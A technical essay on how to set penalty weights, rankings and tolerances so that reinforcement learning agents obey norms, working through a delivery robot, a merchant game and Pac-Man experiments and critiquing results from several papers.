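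The delivery robot has a fee of 10 and γ = 0.9, and its true break-even weight is 2.51. Its task reward at any step lies between 0 and 10. If it commits to the shortcut at step 1 and is penalized for the violation at step 3, H is 2, and the single-charge bound is 10/(0.1 × 0.81), or about 123, which is 49 times the break-even weight.

The bound is so high because it allows for a robot that collects a fee of 10 at every step forever. Each further fact about the task lowers it:

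| What the designer knows | Sufficient weight |
|---|---|
| The reward at each step is between 0 and 10 | 123 |
| The robot earns the fee only once | 12.3 |
| The legal route delivers by step 10 | 7.6 |
| The shortcut delivers at step 6 | 2.51 |

The second row assumes that the violating robot earns its fee immediately and the compliant one never earns it, which gives 10/0.81. The third row subtracts the value of the legal route, 3.87, from the 10 before dividing.

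The gap widens as γ rises. At γ = 0.99 the first row becomes 1,020 and the break-even weight falls to 0.38, so the bound is about 2,700 times the break-even weight. Very large weights can slow or destabilise training. Most of the improvement comes from the second row, for which the designer only has to read the robot's reward function. The last two rows require the travel times of both routes, so the designer has to measure them or build a model of the warehouse.

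## Computing the smallest sufficient weight from a model

The bound for the delivery robot fell from 123 to 2.51 as the designer learned more about the warehouse. If the product MDP is small and the designer knows all its transition probabilities, they can compute the threshold C̄ directly. C̄ is the largest break-even weight of any policy, so the calculation has to include policies that the designer would not have thought of.

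Suppose the robot can also cut a corner of the zone. This puts it inside at step 3 with probability 0.1, and it reaches the customer at step 8 whether or not it strays. At G = 10 and γ = 0.9, the three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Delivers at step | Task value | Discounted violation count | Optimal when C is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut through the zone | 6 | 5.90 | 0.81 | below 1.54 |
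| Cutting the corner | 8 | 4.78 | 0.081 | between 1.54 and 11.22 |
| Legal route | 10 | 3.87 | 0 | above 11.22 |

The robot gives up the shortcut at a charge of 1.54, below the 2.51 at which the shortcut and the legal route have equal value, because cutting the corner is already better than taking the shortcut. It keeps cutting the corner until the charge passes 11.22. Cutting the corner gains only 0.91 in task value over the legal route, less than half of what the shortcut gains, but it incurs the charge in just one run out of ten. The policy with the rarest violations therefore determines how large the weight must be. Raising the charge from 1 to 5 would reduce the violation rate from 100% to 10%, but the designer would still have to more than double the charge to eliminate the remaining violations.

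Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its discounted violation count on the horizontal axis and its task value on the vertical axis. The legal route is at (0, 3.87), the corner at (0.081, 4.78) and the shortcut at (0.81, 5.90). The line from the legal route to the corner has a slope of 11.22, and the line from the corner to the shortcut has a slope of 1.54. These slopes are the thresholds in the table, because a slope is the task value gained per unit of violation. The two lines form the upper boundary of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. C̄ is the slope of the edge that starts at the compliant policy.

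Some policies lie below this edge. Suppose the robot could take a riskier corner, where it strays with probability 0.6 and delivers at step 7. Its task value would be 5.31 and its violation count 0.486. This policy beats the shortcut only when C is above 1.82 and beats the first corner only when C is below 1.31, so it is never optimal. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) states that, in general, a sweep over fixed weights can find only policies on the hull. Policies below the edge have no effect on C̄, so the designer can ignore them when computing it.

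### Finding the hull without listing the policies

An MDP usually has far too many policies to plot. For a single value of C, a designer with a model can instead use value iteration, a standard planning method. It starts with an arbitrary value for each action in each state, then repeatedly replaces each value with the action's immediate reward plus γ times the average, over the possible next states, of the best value available there. When the values stop changing, they are correct for optimal behaviour.

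Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, extended this to every weight at once. Their method, convex hull value iteration, stores a set of vectors for each action instead of a single value. In the robot's case, each vector is a pair (task value, violation count) that describes one way of continuing after the action. One update of an action works like this:

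1. For each possible next state, pool the pairs of all the actions available there, and discard any pair that is not best for some weight.
2. Multiply the remaining pairs by γ and by the probability of reaching that state.
3. Combine the states by adding every pair from one to every pair from another, and discard again.
4. Add the action's own immediate rewards to each pair.

On the shortcut, for example, the robot enters the zone at step 3 and then needs three more steps to deliver, so its best continuation from step 4 is worth (8.1, 0). The update for step 3 multiplies both values by 0.9 and adds one violation, which gives (7.29, 1). Two more updates multiply both values by 0.9 each time, which gives (5.90, 0.81) at the start.

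On the corner, the robot slips into the zone at step 3 with probability 0.1, and the continuation from step 4 has value (6.56, 0) whether or not it slips. Steps 2 to 4 of the update give (5.90, 0.1), which becomes (4.78, 0.081) at the start. The method pools these pairs at the start with (3.87, 0) from the legal route and keeps all three. It would discard (5.31, 0.486) from the riskier corner.

Discarding a pair early is safe if it is worse than another pair at every weight, because it will still be worse after later updates multiply both by γ and add the same reward. Step 3 must try every combination because the agent can choose separately in each state it might reach. If a move leads to one of two states, with three useful pairs in one and two in the other, there are six combinations, of which at most four survive. Barrett and Narayanan prove the method correct by fixing a weight and showing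 that the update then reduces to ordinary value iteration. The method therefore needs no more rounds than ordinary value iteration, although each round takes longer.

They tested it on a grid where an agent collects two resources and takes them home, past two enemy squares that each carry a 10% chance of attack. If attacked, the agent receives a penalty and loses everything it is carrying. At γ = 0.9, only six policies were optimal for at least one choice of positive weights on the two resources and the attacks. One of the six avoided the first enemy square but crossed the second. Neufeld and colleagues test their bolts on a merchant game that is a more elaborate version of this grid.

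### The least weight that makes an agent ethical

A designer can calculate a weight from the hull alone. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) gives an algorithm for this. The paper uses two ethical signals, a penalty for breaking a norm and a reward for praiseworthy acts, and proves that the same weight w on both is enough if some policy is best on both. The algorithm computes the part of the hull that belongs to positive weights, finds the ethically best policies, and solves a set of inequalities for the w at which those policies beat all the others.

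Their example is a small game about civility. Garbage blocks an agent's path to its goal. The agent earns 20 at the goal and loses 1 at every other step. It loses 10 on the norm signal if it throws the garbage at a passer-by, and gains 10 on the praise signal if it pushes the garbage into a bin. The hull has three policies:

| Policy | Task value | Norm value | Praise value | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
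| Throws the garbage at the passer-by | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Spares the passer-by but ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Uses the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

As in the warehouse, an intermediate policy sets the threshold. Under this policy the agent spares the passer-by but leaves the bin alone. It ties with the ethical policy at a weight of exactly 0.7, so Rodriguez-Soto and co-authors require a weight strictly above 0.7 and choose 0.71. An agent trained with that weight learned to use the bin. Comparing only the worst behaviour with the best would put the threshold too low, at w = 4.08/12.4, or about 0.33, where the agent still follows the intermediate policy.

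A weight below 1 can be enough here for an objective that has to come first because the signals are large. At w = 0.71, the agent loses 7.1 for hitting the passer-by and gains 7.1 for using the bin. A weight taken from one paper therefore can't be interpreted without the size of the signal it multiplies. The bolt's signal is 1 per violation, so its weight equals the penalty per violation.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains that the aim of finding the smallest weight is to interfere with the agent's learning as little as possible. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) adds that incentives cost the designer something. That argument applies to rewards for good deeds, but a penalty costs nothing while the agent complies.

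The 2023 paper ranks several values by priority, with the task as one of them but never the first. The ethical policy is best on the first value, then best on the second among policies that tie on the first, and so on. For two objectives, the paper sets the weight to the largest break-even weight over all policies and states, plus a small margin. For more than two, it merges the lower-ranked objectives into one reward and repeats the argument. In a finite MDP, finite weights can therefore reproduce any order of priority.

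To find small weights, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use a linear program, a method for minimising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Their program minimises the ethical policy's total value while requiring that policy to beat every other policy on the hull by a margin ε. But this objective doesn't distinguish small weights from large ones in their example, where a self-driving car must avoid pedestrians and bumpy ground on its way to a destination. The ethical policy scores 6 on the task and 0 on both safety and comfort, so its total value is 6 whatever the weights are. The program returned sufficient weights of 0.55 for safety and 0.75 for comfort, but weights of 55 and 75 would have given the same objective value.

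### One weight for each norm

Neufeld and colleagues applied this method to restraining bolts in 2025. In an ordered normative restraining bolt, the designer supplies the violation formulas and ranks them, but doesn't set any penalties. Each norm becomes a separate objective, whose value is minus the discounted count of its violations. The goal is a "prioritized compliance policy", which minimises violations of the top-ranked norm, then, among the policies that do so, minimises violations of the second, and so on. Because the ranking settles conflicts, such a policy exists even when the agent can't obey every norm.

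Convex hull value iteration then runs on the product MDP, and the designer picks the prioritized compliance policy ρ* from the hull. Writing rᵢ for the charge on norm i and Dᵢ for its discounted violation count, the linear program is

minimise r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N

subject to v_task(ρ*) − Σ rᵢ·Dᵢ(ρ*) ≥ v_task(ρ) − Σ rᵢ·Dᵢ(ρ) + ε for every other policy ρ on the hull, with every rᵢ > 0

Neufeld and colleagues avoid the problem in the car example by minimising the sum of the charges. The delivery robot has only one rule, and the corner gives the binding inequality, so the charge is r = (0.909 + ε)/0.081. With a margin of ε = 0.1, this is about 12.5.

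They ran the method on three versions of the merchant game:

| Norms | Computed charges |
|---|---|
| Reach the market before sunset (ranked first); avoid dangerous areas (ranked second) | 15.5; 57.5 |
| Avoid dangerous areas; if attacked in one, give up your goods | 2.9; 67.7 |
| Do not take wood, except a first log from step 15 onwards | 88.1 |

In the first version, the merchant crosses the dangerous area on the only road to the market to arrive in time, then avoids a second dangerous area even though crossing it would bring in more resources. In the second version, it gives up its goods in the first area, which the game forces it to enter, and stays out of the second. In the third, it leaves the first tree alone, takes wood from a later one once the exception applies, and takes no wood after that.

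The program allows only positive penalties, but an exception needs a reward. Neufeld and colleagues therefore gave the exception the prohibition's weight with the opposite sign, rather than computing its weight with the program.

### Why a weight is not a rank

The market norm outranks the danger norm, but its charge is barely a quarter as large. The ranking determines which norm the merchant breaks when it can't keep both. The charge only has to supply the incentive that the rest of the reward doesn't, and the merchant already has a good reason to go to the market because it sells its goods there.

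In a simplified case without discounting, suppose that going to the market earns the merchant 45 more than staying at home, but requires entering a dangerous area once, for a penalty of 57.5. The trip is then a net loss of 12.5, so the merchant goes if the penalty for missing the deadline is above 12.5. If the market were worth 60 more than staying at home, the merchant would go even with a tiny penalty for missing the deadline. The top-ranked norm can therefore have the smallest weight in the system when the task reward also favors obeying it.

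The car's weights have a similar explanation. Safety outranks comfort but has the lower weight, 0.55 against 0.75. One policy avoids both pedestrians and bumps, so the order of safety and comfort never matters, and the weights only have to make up for the task reward lost by taking the careful route. The order can matter when the task moves up the ranking. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), a journal version of the work, reports that the car's behaviour changes with the ordering of the values.

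A designer who treats weights as ranks may try to strengthen a norm by raising its weight. This is safe for a single rule, since every charge above C̄ works, but not for norms that conflict. In the simplified case, raising the charge for danger from 57.5 to 65 would give the merchant a net loss of 20 for making the trip. The charge for missing the deadline is only 15.5, so the merchant would stay at home and break the deadline norm, which ranks higher.

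Several charges can also combine to deter one policy. Suppose the warehouse has only the shortcut and the legal route, and the shortcut breaks a noise rule as well as the zone rule at step 3. The two charges then have to add up to more than 2.51, and the linear program does not favor any particular split. If it put 2 on the zone and 0.6 on the noise, and the owner later dropped the noise rule, the charge of 2 would be too small to keep the robot out of the zone. Neufeld and colleagues say that suspending a norm may require solving the linear program again, but not recomputing the hull, which already covers every combination of weights.

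The agent's learned values also pose a problem when a norm is suspended. Neufeld and colleagues' agent estimates a separate value for each norm and suspends a norm by ignoring that value when choosing actions. But all of its values describe the policy it learned while the norm was in force. Once the norm is suspended, the agent improves on that policy one action at a time, which may not give the best policy under the new rules.

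### Ties and the guarantee

The main theorem about the ordered bolt states that every policy that is optimal under the computed charges is a prioritized compliance policy. The program requires a positive margin ε, but the proof sets ε to zero, which makes the theorem false. At ε = 0 the program gives the delivery robot a charge of 11.22, the break-even weight at which cutting the corner and taking the legal route have the same value. Cutting the corner is therefore also optimal, although it breaks the rule in one run out of ten. The civility game has the same kind of tie at 0.7.

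The proof is easy to repair with a positive ε, which removes the tie. Every policy's vector of values, including a randomized policy's, is an average of points on the hull or lies below such an average. If the total for ρ* exceeds that of every other point on the hull by at least ε, any policy that matches it must have the same violation counts and the same task value, so every optimal policy from that state is a prioritized compliance policy.

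This also means that, strictly speaking, there is no smallest sufficient weight. Neufeld and colleagues define the charge for a norm as the minimum that ensures the right policy. For the robot, every charge above 11.22 is sufficient but 11.22 itself is not, so the charge depends on the ε the designer chooses.

A tiny ε keeps the charge low but makes learning very hard. At a charge of 11.23, the legal route is better than the corner by less than 0.001 per run. Because the charge falls on only one run in ten, the robot would need about ten million runs along the corner to detect so small a difference. At a charge of 15 it would need about 140. Ciabattoni and Neufeld write in their Robohub article, *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper*, that the guarantee holds "so long as an agent learns optimal behaviour". A designer should therefore choose an ε large enough for the agent to learn that behaviour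 despite the noise.

A prioritized compliance policy must be best in every state, so the full program has an inequality for every state. Taken literally, the program also has no solution when ε is positive. One step from the customer, for example, the shortcut policy and the legal policy both deliver and have the same value of 10, so neither value can exceed the other by ε. In each state, the designer would have to compare only policies whose values differ there.

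In practice, Neufeld and colleagues keep only the inequalities for states in which a run can start. The charges also cover every state that the optimal policy may reach from those states, since an avoidable violation in any of them would raise the count at the start. They don't cover a robot that someone puts down elsewhere. Suppose a distant spot, at least six steps from the start, offers a risky path that delivers in three steps, with a 10% chance of straying into the zone on the first step, and a legal path that delivers in ten. The break-even weight there is (8.10 − 3.87)/0.1, about 42. With a charge of 12.5, the robot obeys the rule on every run from its usual starting point, but takes the risky path if a worker leaves it at that spot.

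### The cost, and the model

Computing the hull takes most of the time. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured this on artificial grids with seven cells along each dimension and one objective per dimension:

| Objectives | States | Seconds to compute the hull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 |
| 6 | 117,649 | 696 |
| 7 | 823,543 | 17,272 |

Picking out the ethical policy and solving the linear program each took less than a hundredth of a second. Each added objective multiplied the number of states by seven, but multiplied the running time by about 8, then 14, then 25. With more objectives, the hull has more points and combining sets of points is slower. Of the 64 combinations of grid size and number of objectives, 13 took more than ten hours.

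The merchant's first pair of charges, 15.5 and 57.5, took about 2.5 hours to compute on one core of a server processor and used less than 256 GB of memory. Neufeld and colleagues ran the other two cases on a machine with 16 GB and call their weights fairly trivial to compute. The sunset norm probably explains part of the difference, because its automaton has to record whether the duty is still pending. A plain prohibition adds no reachable states, since the bolt resets its automaton at the moment of violation. Neufeld and colleagues describe the overhead of computing the weights as steep and name it as an obstacle to more complex environments.

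A deeper problem is that the method needs a model. Neufeld and colleagues describe their work as model-free reinforcement learning, where the agent has no model of its environment and learns by exploring. But each update in convex hull value iteration averages over the possible next states, so it requires their probabilities. A designer who has them can compute the best compliant policy without any weight, by deleting the forbidden actions and running ordinary value iteration on the rest. The weight is still useful when the designer and the learner are different parties. A regulator with a simulator of the warehouse could calculate the weight for an operator's robot, which would then use it while learning on the real floor.

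A penalty computed from a simulator can be too small if the simulator is inaccurate. If the simulator gives the robot a 10% chance of slipping on the corner but the real chance is 5%, the threshold is 22.4, and a robot with a penalty of 12.5 will still cut the corner.

Barrett and Narayanan suggest that an agent could also learn the hull from experience with an off-policy method, which can evaluate policies other than the one the agent is following. The agent would no longer need a model, but it would still need data on rare events. Suppose the robot tries the corner 20 times while learning the hull. With probability 12% it never slips, and the corner then looks like a compliant policy worth 4.78. The shortcut is the only violating policy left, and the computed threshold is 1.39. At that value, the robot cuts through the zone on every run in the real warehouse, because the corner only becomes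 better than the shortcut at 1.54.

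## Ranking the constraint above the task without a weight

A designer can avoid choosing a weight by keeping the two rewards separate. The agent learns one value for violations and another for the task. It discards every action that isn't best on violations and uses the task value to choose among the rest. Hahn, Perez and colleagues, in *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning*, name weighting and ranking as the two dominant ways to express preferences among objectives. The linear program for the merchant's norms turned a ranking into weights before training, whereas here the agent applies the ranking directly each time it acts.

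### Two values and one choice

The agent keeps two estimates for every action in every state. The violation value is minus the discounted violation count, which the agent learns from a signal of −1 at each violation. The task value comes from the task reward alone. To choose an action, the agent does the following:

1. It finds the highest violation value among the available actions.
2. It keeps only the actions that reach that value.
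3. Among those, it takes the action with the highest task value.

For the delivery robot at G = 10 and γ = 0.9, with a second and longer legal route added, the values at the start are:

| Route | Violation value | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut through the zone | −0.81 | 5.90 |
| Cutting the corner | −0.081 | 4.78 |
| Legal route, delivers at step 10 | 0 | 3.87 |
| Legal route, delivers at step 12 | 0 | 3.14 |

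The robot keeps the two legal routes and takes the faster one. Raising the fee from 10 to 10,000 does not change its choice, because the fee is not part of the first comparison.

Task values learned with standard Q-learning can be misleading here, because Q-learning assumes the agent will take the action with the highest task value at the next step, even if the constraint forbids it. Suppose one corridor leads to a junction where the robot can either cross the zone and deliver at step 6 or take a detour and deliver at step 14. Another corridor leads to a legal delivery at step 10. Both corridors have a violation value of 0, since the robot can still comply at the junction. If the task value assumes the crossing, the first corridor looks worth 5.90, so the robot enters it. At the junction it takes the detour to comply and gets 2.54, when the second corridor would have given it 3.87.

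An agent can follow the ranking at every step and still perform the task worse than the constraint forces it to. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this by letting the task value consider only next actions that survive the comparison on violations.

### Why the size of the punishment drops out

If the designer changes the signal from −1 to −1,000, the robot's violation values become −810, −81, 0 and 0. The same two routes are still best, so the robot behaves as before. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, by Emery Neufeld, proves this for any policy and any two punishments. Multiplying the punishment by a positive constant multiplies every policy's violation value by that constant, so their order doesn't change.

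The abstract makes a broader claim, that the approach is effective for several learning methods and any size of punishment. One of those methods multiplies the violation value by a weight and adds it to the task value. With that method, the size of the punishment still matters unless someone recalculates the weight, because only the product of the size and the weight affects the agent.

Neufeld tested both methods in a small version of Pac-Man, on a 5 × 3 grid with one ghost that moves at random. The penalties are those of the full game, and Pac-Man gains 500 for eating all the food. After swallowing a power pellet it can eat the ghost for 200 points, which the rule forbids. A theorem prover decided from a written list of norms whether each action was forbidden. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. In some tests the theorem prover also filtered out forbidden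 actions during play:

| Agent | Filter during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | no | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Weighted sum | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Strict ranking | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0.0 |
| Weighted sum | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |
| Strict ranking | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

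The weighted sum and the ranking led to the same policy, as they should when the weight is large enough. But every run used a punishment of 1, so the experiment didn't test whether its size matters, and the claim about size depends on the proof.

Both agents still ate a ghost about once in seven games, although the filtered results show that the game allows almost perfect compliance. The training was probably incomplete. If the table of values starts at zero, as is common, an action the agent has never seen punished has a violation value of 0, the best possible. Ranking the constraint first prevents a large task reward from outweighing it, but doesn't help the agent avoid violations it has not yet encountered.

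### Counting violations when some are unavoidable

The 2022 signal is the same whether an action breaks one norm or several, which matters when the agent can't avoid a violation. The merchant's norms are to avoid dangerous areas and to give up its goods if bandits attack it in one. It has to pass through the first dangerous area, and once inside, it breaks the first norm whatever it does. Fighting and giving up its goods therefore receive the same punishment, and the merchant fights because that has the higher task value.

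*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) adds a count of the norms each action breaks at the current step. From the actions with the best violation value, the agent keeps those with the lowest count, then takes the one with the highest task value. With this change, the merchant gives up its goods and avoids the second area, as it does under the computed charges. On a map with four dangerous areas, it enters the second area because going round would take it through two more.

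Neufeld proves that this policy minimises a discounted count, and describes the count as the expected total number of violations. But the count in the proof adds 1 for each step with any violation, however many norms the agent breaks in that step. At γ = 0.9, breaking three norms in one step therefore adds 1 to the count, while breaking one norm in each of two successive steps adds 1.9, so the agent would choose the three violations over the two.

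Discounting also makes the agent favour later violations, as it did with the robot's two places to wait, so the choice of γ still matters even though ranking removes the weight. At γ = 0.9, the merchant breaks the rule once now to avoid two violations 5 and 7 steps later, but not to avoid two that come 7 and 9 steps later.

### The tolerance is a hidden weight

Under strict ranking, the task value affects the choice only when actions tie for the best violation value. In a table that starts at zero, actions that can never lead to a forced violation stay at exactly 0, so the delivery robot's two legal routes tie. But suppose that on every route, workers accidentally push the robot into the zone at step 3 in 1% of runs. All routes round the zone then have a true violation value of −0.0081, but after 100 runs each estimate has a typical error of about the same size. The robot takes whichever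 route happened to have fewer accidents, even if it delivers much later. Neural networks cause the same problem even without accidents, because their estimates for two equally good actions almost never match exactly.

A strict rule can discard an action that is practically as good as the best one, as in Alcaraz's example of two learned values, 0.999 and 0.998. The usual remedy is a tolerance. His version keeps every action whose violation value is within δ of the best. He tested it on a simulated taxi that could save time by crossing a forbidden strip of pavement. With δ = 1, enough to allow one violation, the taxi crossed the strip and earned more than the strict version.

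With δ = 0.1, the delivery robot keeps the corner as well as the legal routes, because the corner's violation value is −0.081. It then cuts the corner on every run, because the corner has a higher task value, and strays into the zone one time in ten. It would do so even if the corner raised its task value by only 0.01. With a weight, the robot would cut the corner only if the gain in task value exceeded the weighted violation, but with a tolerance, it accepts a violation within δ for any gain at all.

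The size of the punishment now matters again. If each violation costs 10, the corner has a violation value of −0.81, and a tolerance of 0.1 excludes it. What counts is the tolerance divided by the punishment, and the designer must set that ratio as carefully as a weight. If the robot strays on the corner with probability p, the requirements are:

| Probability of straying, p | Tolerance must be below (punishment 1) | Weight must be above |
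|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 11.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.0081 | 112 |
| 0.001 | 0.00081 | 1,122 |

Both columns depend on the rarest violation. The tolerance has one advantage: it doesn't depend on the fee, so a regulator who knows the warehouse but not the operator's prices could set it. However, the operator would have to build the two values and the selection rule into the agent, whereas a restraining bolt only adds a number to the reward.

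A tolerance must also be larger than the errors in the estimates. With a 1% rate of accidental pushes, the robot would need about 10,000 runs on each route to reduce the typical error to 0.0008. A designer who wanted to exclude a corner with p = 0.001 would need even more runs.

Alcaraz suggests setting the tolerance as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst available violation values, which makes the size of the punishment irrelevant again. But then adding a worse way to break the rule loosens the tolerance and can make the robot less compliant. At 10%, cutting the corner is just within the delivery robot's tolerance, because the corner is a tenth as risky as the shortcut. If the owner bricks up the shortcut, the corner becomes the worst option and the robot stops cutting it.

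### When ranked learning converges

Skalse and colleagues prove that their method converges to a policy that is best on the top-ranked reward and, among such policies, best on the next, and so on. They require five conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The rewards have upper and lower limits.
- The discount factors are below 1, or every policy eventually ends the run.
- The learning rates shrink neither too fast nor too slowly, which also means that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
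- The tolerance is positive and smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions in the same state, for any of the rewards.

They call the last condition quite strong and note that one can't generally work out the limit in advance. Taken literally, the condition is stronger than they can have intended. If two actions tie, the smallest difference is zero, so no tolerance qualifies. If no two actions ever tie, the top-ranked value always narrows the choice to one action, so the task value never affects the choice. The condition makes sense if it covers only pairs of actions whose values differ.

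Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance τ, the policy's loss on each of the two top-ranked rewards is at most τ/(1−γ) once learning has settled. The bound is divided by 1−γ because the agent can use the tolerance again at every step. With τ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the robot may take a 5% risk of a violation at each step of an endless run. It then breaks the rule about once every 20 steps, and its discounted count of violations reaches the limit of 5.

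Small delays can add up in the same way. Suppose the top-ranked rule gives a reward of 1 when the robot returns to its dock, and γ is 0.999. Returning one step later is worth 0.999, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows the robot to work one more step. The robot does this at every step and never returns.

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) ranks rules for endless runs by importance and aims to maximise the probability of satisfying each in turn. With undiscounted probabilities, the robot could put off its return forever even at a tolerance of zero. Working for one more step leaves the probability of an eventual return at 1, so an agent that selects actions one at a time has no reason to reject that step. The third condition of Skalse and colleagues rules this out.

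Skalse and colleagues also have a version that adjusts the policy directly instead of choosing actions by comparing their values. It improves the task objective on the condition that the violation objective stays within a tolerance of the level already reached. A multiplier on the violation objective enforces this condition and grows while the policy fails to meet it. Each update therefore still follows a weighted sum of the two objectives, but the training process, rather than the designer, sets the weight.

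### The car that never leaves the garage

In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues argued against strict ranking with the example of a self-driving car whose top-ranked norm is to avoid collisions. Any trip carries some risk of a collision, so if the risk in the garage is zero, the car stays parked when its passenger asks for a trip, however small the risk of driving and however important the trip. It stays parked even if a lower-ranked norm requires it to take an injured person to hospital.

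Neufeld had already seen this happen in the 2022 experiments. In a larger maze with two ghosts, Pac-Man could get trapped between them after a power pellet and have no choice but to eat one. The agent now estimated its values from a few features of the maze, because a full table of values would have been too large. Under the weighted sum, it won 91.9% of its games and ate about 0.03 ghosts per game. Under strict ranking, it stood still at its starting point for the whole game.

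The garage problem may not fully explain that result. If Pac-Man can clear the maze without eating a power pellet, it can win with no risk of eating a ghost, so it stayed still because the risk estimates were inaccurate. Strict ranking treats an estimation error of one in a million the same as a real risk of that size.

A defender of strict ranking can reply that the parked car is doing what a hard constraint requires. The rule was to hold however much task reward the car lost, and a car that drives accepts some risk of collision in exchange for trips. A sufficiently large weight would have the same effect. If a trip earns a reward of 10 and carries a one-in-a-million risk of collision, a car with a collision penalty above 10 million also stays parked. The parked car is therefore an objection to hard constraints on collisions, whichever method enforces them.

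This reply seems right, but it limits where a hard constraint makes sense. The delivery robot can stay out of the zone through its choice of route, and nobody would object if it always did so. But people who buy cars don't want the risk of collision to be as low as possible regardless of everything else. Ranking the duty to make the trip above avoiding collisions doesn't help much, because the car would then drive at walking pace if that were even slightly safer.

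A designer who would accept one collision in a million trips can state that as a threshold. The ranking in Neufeld's 2022 experiments included a threshold, which Neufeld set to zero. With a threshold of −0.000001, the agent would treat all actions at or above that violation value as equally good and choose among them by task value. But the agent applies the same threshold at each decision without subtracting the risk it has already taken, so the risk of a whole trip can exceed the threshold.

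### Ranking by powers of a large number

Strict ranking and weighting agree more closely than the garage dispute suggests. Neufeld and colleagues cite a 1983 result by Sherali and Soyster, which states that a large enough number b can turn a ranking into a weighted sum. Number the objectives from 0 for the least important to k for the most important, and write xᵢ for how well a solution does on objective i. If some solution satisfies the ranking, there is a number b₀ such that, for every b ≥ b₀, that solution maximises

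x₀ + b·x₁ + b²·x₂ + … + bᵏ·xₖ

For the delivery robot, objective 0 is the task and objective 1 is the negative of the discounted violation count, so b is the charge C. Any b above 11.22 gives the same behaviour as the strict ranking.

With several norms, the designer has one number to choose where the linear program would compute a separate charge for each norm. The price is much larger weights. In the merchant's first case, if b were the 57.5 that the program computed for the danger norm, the charge for the top-ranked deadline norm would be 57.5², or about 3,306, more than 200 times the computed 15.5. (Neufeld and colleagues choose a deliberately small b when they score policies in a search for weights, so that the ranking becomes less strict.)

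Neufeld and colleagues went back to a single summed reward partly because they knew of no standard deep learning library that supports several objectives at once. But the weighted sum is equivalent to strict ranking only under a restriction on the set of solutions, such as finitely many policies. For the agent with infinitely many actions, each less risky than the last, strict ranking would select the safe action, but no finite b would make the agent choose it.

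## Searching for a weight by training and reading the result

A designer can also search for a weight by picking one, training an agent with it, measuring how the agent behaves, and repeating this with other weights. This requires only a simulator in which the agent can train, whereas calculating a weight from bounds requires the range of the task reward, and computing one from the convex hull requires every transition probability. If an agent behaves poorly, the designer can't tell from that result alone whether to change the weight or the training, because the result depends on both.

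### A search over charges in Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues searched for a weight in 2026 because computing the hull was infeasible for a larger game of Pac-Man. Their maze has 5 × 18 cells, 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts that move at random. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each food pellet, and the other rewards are the same as in the smaller game, including 200 points for each ghost it eats after a power pellet. The highest possible score is 1,795, of which 800 comes from eating ghosts four times.

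They built six sets of norms from four parts:

- The vegan norm forbids eating ghosts.
- A permission, which turns "vegan" into "vegetarian", allows Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost.
- The hungry norm requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- The penalty norm requires Pac-Man to stop for one turn after eating a ghost.

The agent is a neural network that receives 83 features of the game and the current state of each norm's automaton. Neufeld and colleagues used two learning algorithms, the deep Q-network (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts action probabilities directly and limits how far they move in one update. They chose an algorithm and a training length for each set of norms in preliminary runs with hand-set penalties. The choices ranged from 2.5 million steps of DQN for the vegan norm to 20 million steps of PPO for the vegan and hungry norms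 together.

They then ran 100 trials for each set of norms. A trial went like this:

1. An optimiser chose a charge between 50 and 5,000 for each norm, favouring charges similar to those that had done well so far.
2. Five agents trained from scratch with these charges.
3. Each agent played 1,000 games.
4. A formula combined the average game score and the average number of violations into one number, ζ, which the optimiser tried to maximise.

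Training one agent for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core. A search with 500 such agents therefore takes about 2,500 core-hours, or 104 days on a single core, although the five agents in a trial can train in parallel.

### The formula contains a weight of its own

The number that the optimiser maximises is

ζ = S/1795 + Σ b^w(i) · (1 − Vᵢ/Mᵢ), summed over the norms

where S is the average game score, Vᵢ is the average number of violations of norm i, and Mᵢ is the largest number possible in one game. The rank w(i) is 1 for the least important norm and rises with importance, and two norms may share a rank. Neufeld and colleagues set b to 10.

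For the vegan norm alone, ζ is S/1795 + 10·(1 − V/4). Eating one more ghost per game lowers ζ by 2.5, as much as losing 4,488 points of game score, so the designer has still chosen a weight by choosing b. If training always found the optimal policy, the search would be unnecessary, because an agent trained with a penalty of 4,488 per ghost would have the highest ζ, apart from the effect of discounting. The search is useful because training is imperfect, and it finds a penalty at which a particular algorithm, trained for a particular number of steps, produces a good agent.

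When norms conflict, b also determines how many violations of one norm count as much as one violation of another. In the set that combines the hungry norm with the lower-ranked vegetarian norm, Pac-Man can miss its deadline at most once in a game and eat the forbidden ghost at most twice. One missed deadline therefore counts as much as eating 2b forbidden ghosts, which is 20 at b = 10 and 200 at b = 100.

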